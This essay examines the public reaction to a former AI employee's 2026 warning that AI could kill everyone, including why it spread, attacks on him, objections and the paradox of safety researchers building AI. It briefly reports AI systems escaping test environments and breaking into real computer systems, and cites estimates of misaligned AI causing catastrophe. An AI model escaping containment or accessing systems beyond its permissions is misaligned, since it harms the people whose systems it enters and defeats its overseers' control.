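Politicians reacted within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent, said he would soon introduce a bill he had already been drafting, which would pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, sees this as a shift in the Overton window, because earlier resignations had not drawn such a response from both parties.

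### Why this warning spread

Coxon's first post had more than 100 million views within days and 169 million by 13 September. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his statement got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril". His warning got about 1 million views.

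These figures count views, and one person can view a post several times, so Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, goes too far in saying that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Only about one view in 200 led to a like. The post about AI killing everyone had 24 million views when Zeteo reproduced it, far fewer than the first post, so many people probably saw the accusation of gambling with lives but not the claim about extinction. However, the counts for Leike and Sharma have the same flaws, and these flaws can't explain a gap this large.

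A fourth warning came in July 2026 in an open letter, which urged Washington to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. More than 1,100 people who worked at the leading AI companies signed it, among them the chief scientist of OpenAI and co-founders of Anthropic.

| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Employees' letter, July 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
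| Came from company insiders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Most Americans opposed data centres | No | Opinion was turning | Yes | Yes |
| Followed the summer's AI escapes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spoke of a danger to everyone in blunt terms | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Current staff publicly backed it | Little sign of it | Little sign of it | Yes, by signing | Yes, within hours |

Being an insider can't explain the difference, since all four warnings came from insiders and Coxon was less senior than several of the others. Lichtenberg stresses hostility to data centres. Polls found that this hostility became a majority view in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing. Local opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. Anger at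 AI companies may well make people more willing to believe the worst of them. But 77% in the same survey were worried about electricity prices, which is a very different concern from extinction.

Coxon attributes the attention he received to timing. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had escaped from test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced during the summer that their models had broken into real computer systems. These incidents gave the public a real event to consider, as the comet that struck Jupiter had done for asteroids. But the employees' letter also followed an escape and drew much less attention. Its request for pacing tools was duller than Coxon's wording, but Sharma had also been blunt and hardly anyone noticed.

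paddo argues that the thread spread because senior people still working at the companies confirmed it, and adopts Mowshowitz's term for this, a preference cascade. People who have been hiding an opinion reveal it once enough others do, which ends pluralistic ignorance. Hubinger replied early enough to have helped the thread spread, but Wang replied the next day, when it was already famous, so its popularity may have prompted some of the support. Coxon had also planned for publicity. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes.

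Once a warning is widely visible, it can keep spreading without any further cause, because repetition alone makes a claim seem more plausible, whether it is true or false. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade.

In a related economic model, the information cascade, a crowd can reach the wrong answer even though everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose people decide one after another whether a warning is sound. Each has a private hunch that is right two times in three, and can see what earlier people decided. If the first two agree, the third should join them even against a contrary hunch, because two hunches outweigh one, and everyone afterwards should do the same. If the first two disagree, their hunches cancel out and the next two start afresh. However large the crowd grows, it settles on the wrong answer one time in five (1/9 ÷ (1/9 + 4/9)). If a million people with independent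 hunches voted in secret instead, the majority would almost certainly be right.

Most likely, the summer's incidents prepared an audience, Hubinger's reply gave reporters a number and a senior source to cite, and the attention then drew more attention. One episode can't show how much each factor contributed. Cascades amplify sound and unsound warnings alike, so Coxon's 169 million views are hardly better evidence that AI is dangerous than Sharma's 1 million.

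### The attacks on Coxon

Critics first attacked Coxon's lack of seniority. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that he could be so definite "after six weeks on the job", a reply that Osterhout (2026) reproduces in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*. Others called him an entry-level employee. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, rejects Coxon's forecast but defends him on this point. He notes that Coxon had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI, and suspects that an inaccurate AI-generated profile led to some of the false claims. Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months, but paddo gives July as his starting date, which would mean ten weeks at most. Either way, saying that he spent "three years" at both companies makes his time at Anthropic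 sound longer than it was. Although he was fairly junior, he had worked at the two companies long enough to learn what his colleagues feared.

The political charge against Coxon has the least evidence. One widely shared thread called him a Democratic operative, but according to Marcus it offered no real evidence. Bolt (2026) suggested in the headline of an article on the conservative site Townhall, *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, that there was more to Coxon's departure than he had said. Coxon's arrangement with The Wall Street Journal shows that he wanted publicity, which is normal for somebody leaving with a message, but it isn't evidence of party ties.

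Others suspected him of talking up Anthropic before it sold shares to the public. But its employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares outright, and he left after four. He could have profited from a higher valuation by staying until November. He still holds shares in OpenAI, which would gain value if his warning made AI seem more powerful and lose value if governments imposed the ban he suggested. He may also benefit in other ways, since he told Wired that he might turn to independent commentary on AI. On balance, the money he gave up is evidence that he was sincere.

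The strongest of these criticisms concerns Coxon's expertise. He trained models and did not specialise in making them safe, though ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced him as "a former safety researcher". He can speak with authority about how fast models improve and what people at the companies believe, but he has no special knowledge of how an AI would kill eight billion people or how governments would respond. Marcus makes much the same distinction and complains that reporters rarely do. Any mistakes Coxon may have made on those subjects would not affect Hubinger's estimate, although that estimate is also a personal judgement.

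Some critics treated Coxon's warning as a symptom of mental illness. *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (Hamiel, 2026) calls the claim "absolutely preposterous" and pictures Coxon inhaling the factory's fumes. This is the same kind of insult as the jibes about Sagan's arrogance. Coxon thought even the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", because the companies' chief executives had said similar things in public.

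### Objections to the warning itself

Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, observes that Coxon said AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that people tend to drop the "could" when they repeat a date. For AI to cause extinction by 2030, dangerous systems would have to exist by then, companies would have to deploy them, and the systems would have to defeat every safeguard. Evidence that such systems will exist is not evidence that they will defeat every safeguard. Forecasters also can't simply multiply their guesses for each step, because the steps may not be independent. If each of the three has a 50% chance, the combined chance is 12.5% if they are independent, but 50% if whatever causes the first also guarantees the others.

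Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula in which risk is hazard times exposure times vulnerability. He argues that "AI" is too vague to serve as the hazard and that much more ordinary losses are more likely. He also wonders what could be "similarly bad" to extinction, a phrase he takes from the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks. People who use such phrases usually mean a permanent loss of human control. His objection about the hazard is harder to answer, because Coxon was talking about machines that nobody has built, which engineers can't inspect as they would a chemical plant.

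Philip Ball, a science writer, argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, so interviewers accept their estimates without asking where they come from. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a figure above 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only express shock. Ball is right that skill at building AI doesn't make someone an expert on the fate of civilisation, but outsiders can hardly judge the danger without the builders' evidence about what their systems do. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts took a more practical view and thought the recorded incidents called for tighter oversight rather than panic.

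### Marketing and distraction

In *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, Tenbarge (2026) describes a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". This is a weak explanation of what Coxon and Hubinger were doing. Few marketing departments would want a senior employee to announce that the company has no plan for its most dangerous product, especially when a senator is drafting a bill to halt the work. The suspicion is still understandable, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares, and saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful.

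Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a better argument, which works even if Amodei is sincere. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting Anthropic's chief executive decide how fast everyone should go, because Anthropic was winning that race and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A limit on speed benefits whichever company is ahead. Amodei's essay lends this some support, since he writes that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This conflict of interest should be remedied by having someone else set the limits, which Amodei's later steps partly allow for, but it is no reason to think the danger is imaginary.

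Marcus complains instead that constant attention to the end of the world has made it harder to deal with the harm AI already does. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about bias, disinformation and lost jobs. Every group worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

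This is good evidence that one worry doesn't displace the other in readers' minds. Newspapers and parliaments are different because newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. A senator who spends September on a pause bill may have less time for a bill on biased hiring software, and a survey of readers can't measure that.

### People who fear AI and build it

Hubinger's reply puzzled many outsiders more than Coxon's resignation did. Hubinger believes AI has a more than one-in-ten chance of killing everyone within a decade, and he works for a company building it. Zeteo asked whether it wasn't his job to produce the missing plan.

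His two positions can be consistent, depending on what would happen if he or his company stopped. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 12% with a careful company in the race and 15% without it. The company should stay, even though 12% is appalling. But if the chance without it is 10%, because one fewer competitor would let the others slow down, it should leave. Amodei relies on the first kind of reasoning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds and argues that the risk depends on how people build and govern it (Amodei, 2026).

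Every company can believe it is the careful one. If they all join the race to make it safer, together they may make it faster and more dangerous than if none had joined. Stanciuc calls this a trap, not hypocrisy. People caught in it can show good faith by supporting rules that would bind their own employer, as the signatories of the July letter did in a mild form. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Coxon had already given up his equity, which is more convincing than offering to.

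In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, published in November, Alex Wennerberg (2026) described attending a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx. Wennerberg asked why activists worried about extinction had so little to do with people protesting against data centres, and the audience laughed. The audience wasn't typical, since they admired Marx, who regards the AI apocalypse as a story that helps companies sell their products. But if even people hostile to AI companies laugh at the subject, anger about data centres can't have convinced all of them that the danger is real.

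Wennerberg assumes the researchers are sincere and asks why they have such trouble convincing people of it. He thinks Hubinger mentioned the possible death of everyone as if it were a "fun little factoid". The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris made the opposite mistake, putting his warning in a long and carefully qualified post. He wrote that there was perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Wennerberg says he and most people would go out of their minds if they believed anything like this. He finds Stop AI's protesters easier to understand, because nobody who sees them chained to OpenAI's gates doubts that they mean it.

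He also suggests that the calm researchers secretly enjoy the drama. Some may, and Rodriguez admits to an early thrill of that kind, but a calm tone is poor evidence of it. People who think about a danger every day get used to it, and researchers have good reason to value a clear head. Their calm can still make the danger seem less serious. In the smoke-filled room, students took their cue from companions who shrugged and went on writing, and listeners may reasonably take theirs from a calm researcher. Passengers don't mistake a pilot's steady voice for indifference when they can feel the plane turning back, but a researcher who describes the danger calmly and then returns to work at an AI company gives listeners no such sign of concern.
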